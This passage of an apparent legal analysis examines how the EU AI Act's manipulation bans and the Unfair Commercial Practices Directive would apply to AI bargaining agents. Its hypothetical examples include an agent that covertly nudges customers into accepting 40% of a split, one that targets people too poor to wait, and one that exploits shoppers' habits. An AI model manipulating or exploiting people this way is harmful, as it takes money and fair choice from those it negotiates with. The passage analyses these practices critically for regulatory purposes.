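The third condition is difficult to apply when the policy is hidden. According to the Commission, an informed decision requires knowing the relevant facts, including how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. People in the cursor game did not know this. But if they would have chosen the same position anyway, it is hard to argue that the secrecy changed their decision.

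Many cases would fail because the harm to each person is too small. Suppose a company's agent and a customer are dividing €200 a month, and the agent gets the customer to accept 40% instead of half. The customer loses €20 a month, or €240 a year. If the agent does this to 100,000 customers, the company gains €24 million a year. The Commission considers the number of people affected when judging whether harm is significant, but it also expects the effect on individuals to be material and significant in each case. Many small losses may therefore not be enough, even if the total is very large. The same agent could do much more harm to each person if it were negotiating salaries.

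Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI systems that cause significant harm by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. This could matter for an agent that works out who is too poor to wait for a better offer and demands more from them, which it might do without hiding anything.

The Commission also expects developers to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation that they can reasonably foresee, and to exclude prohibited uses in their contracts with the businesses that use their systems. It encourages them to be open about how their systems work and to give users suitable controls. For a bargaining agent, being open could mean telling people that it predicts their responses and chooses its offers accordingly.

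An agent that doesn't breach the AI Act may still breach consumer law. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a purchasing decision they would not otherwise have taken. Authorities don't have to prove that the practice changed anyone's behaviour. The directive may therefore pose a greater legal risk than the AI Act to a shop whose agent wins customers' trust with low prices and then exploits their habits. However, it protects only consumers, so it would not cover, for example, a small business that bargains with a larger one.
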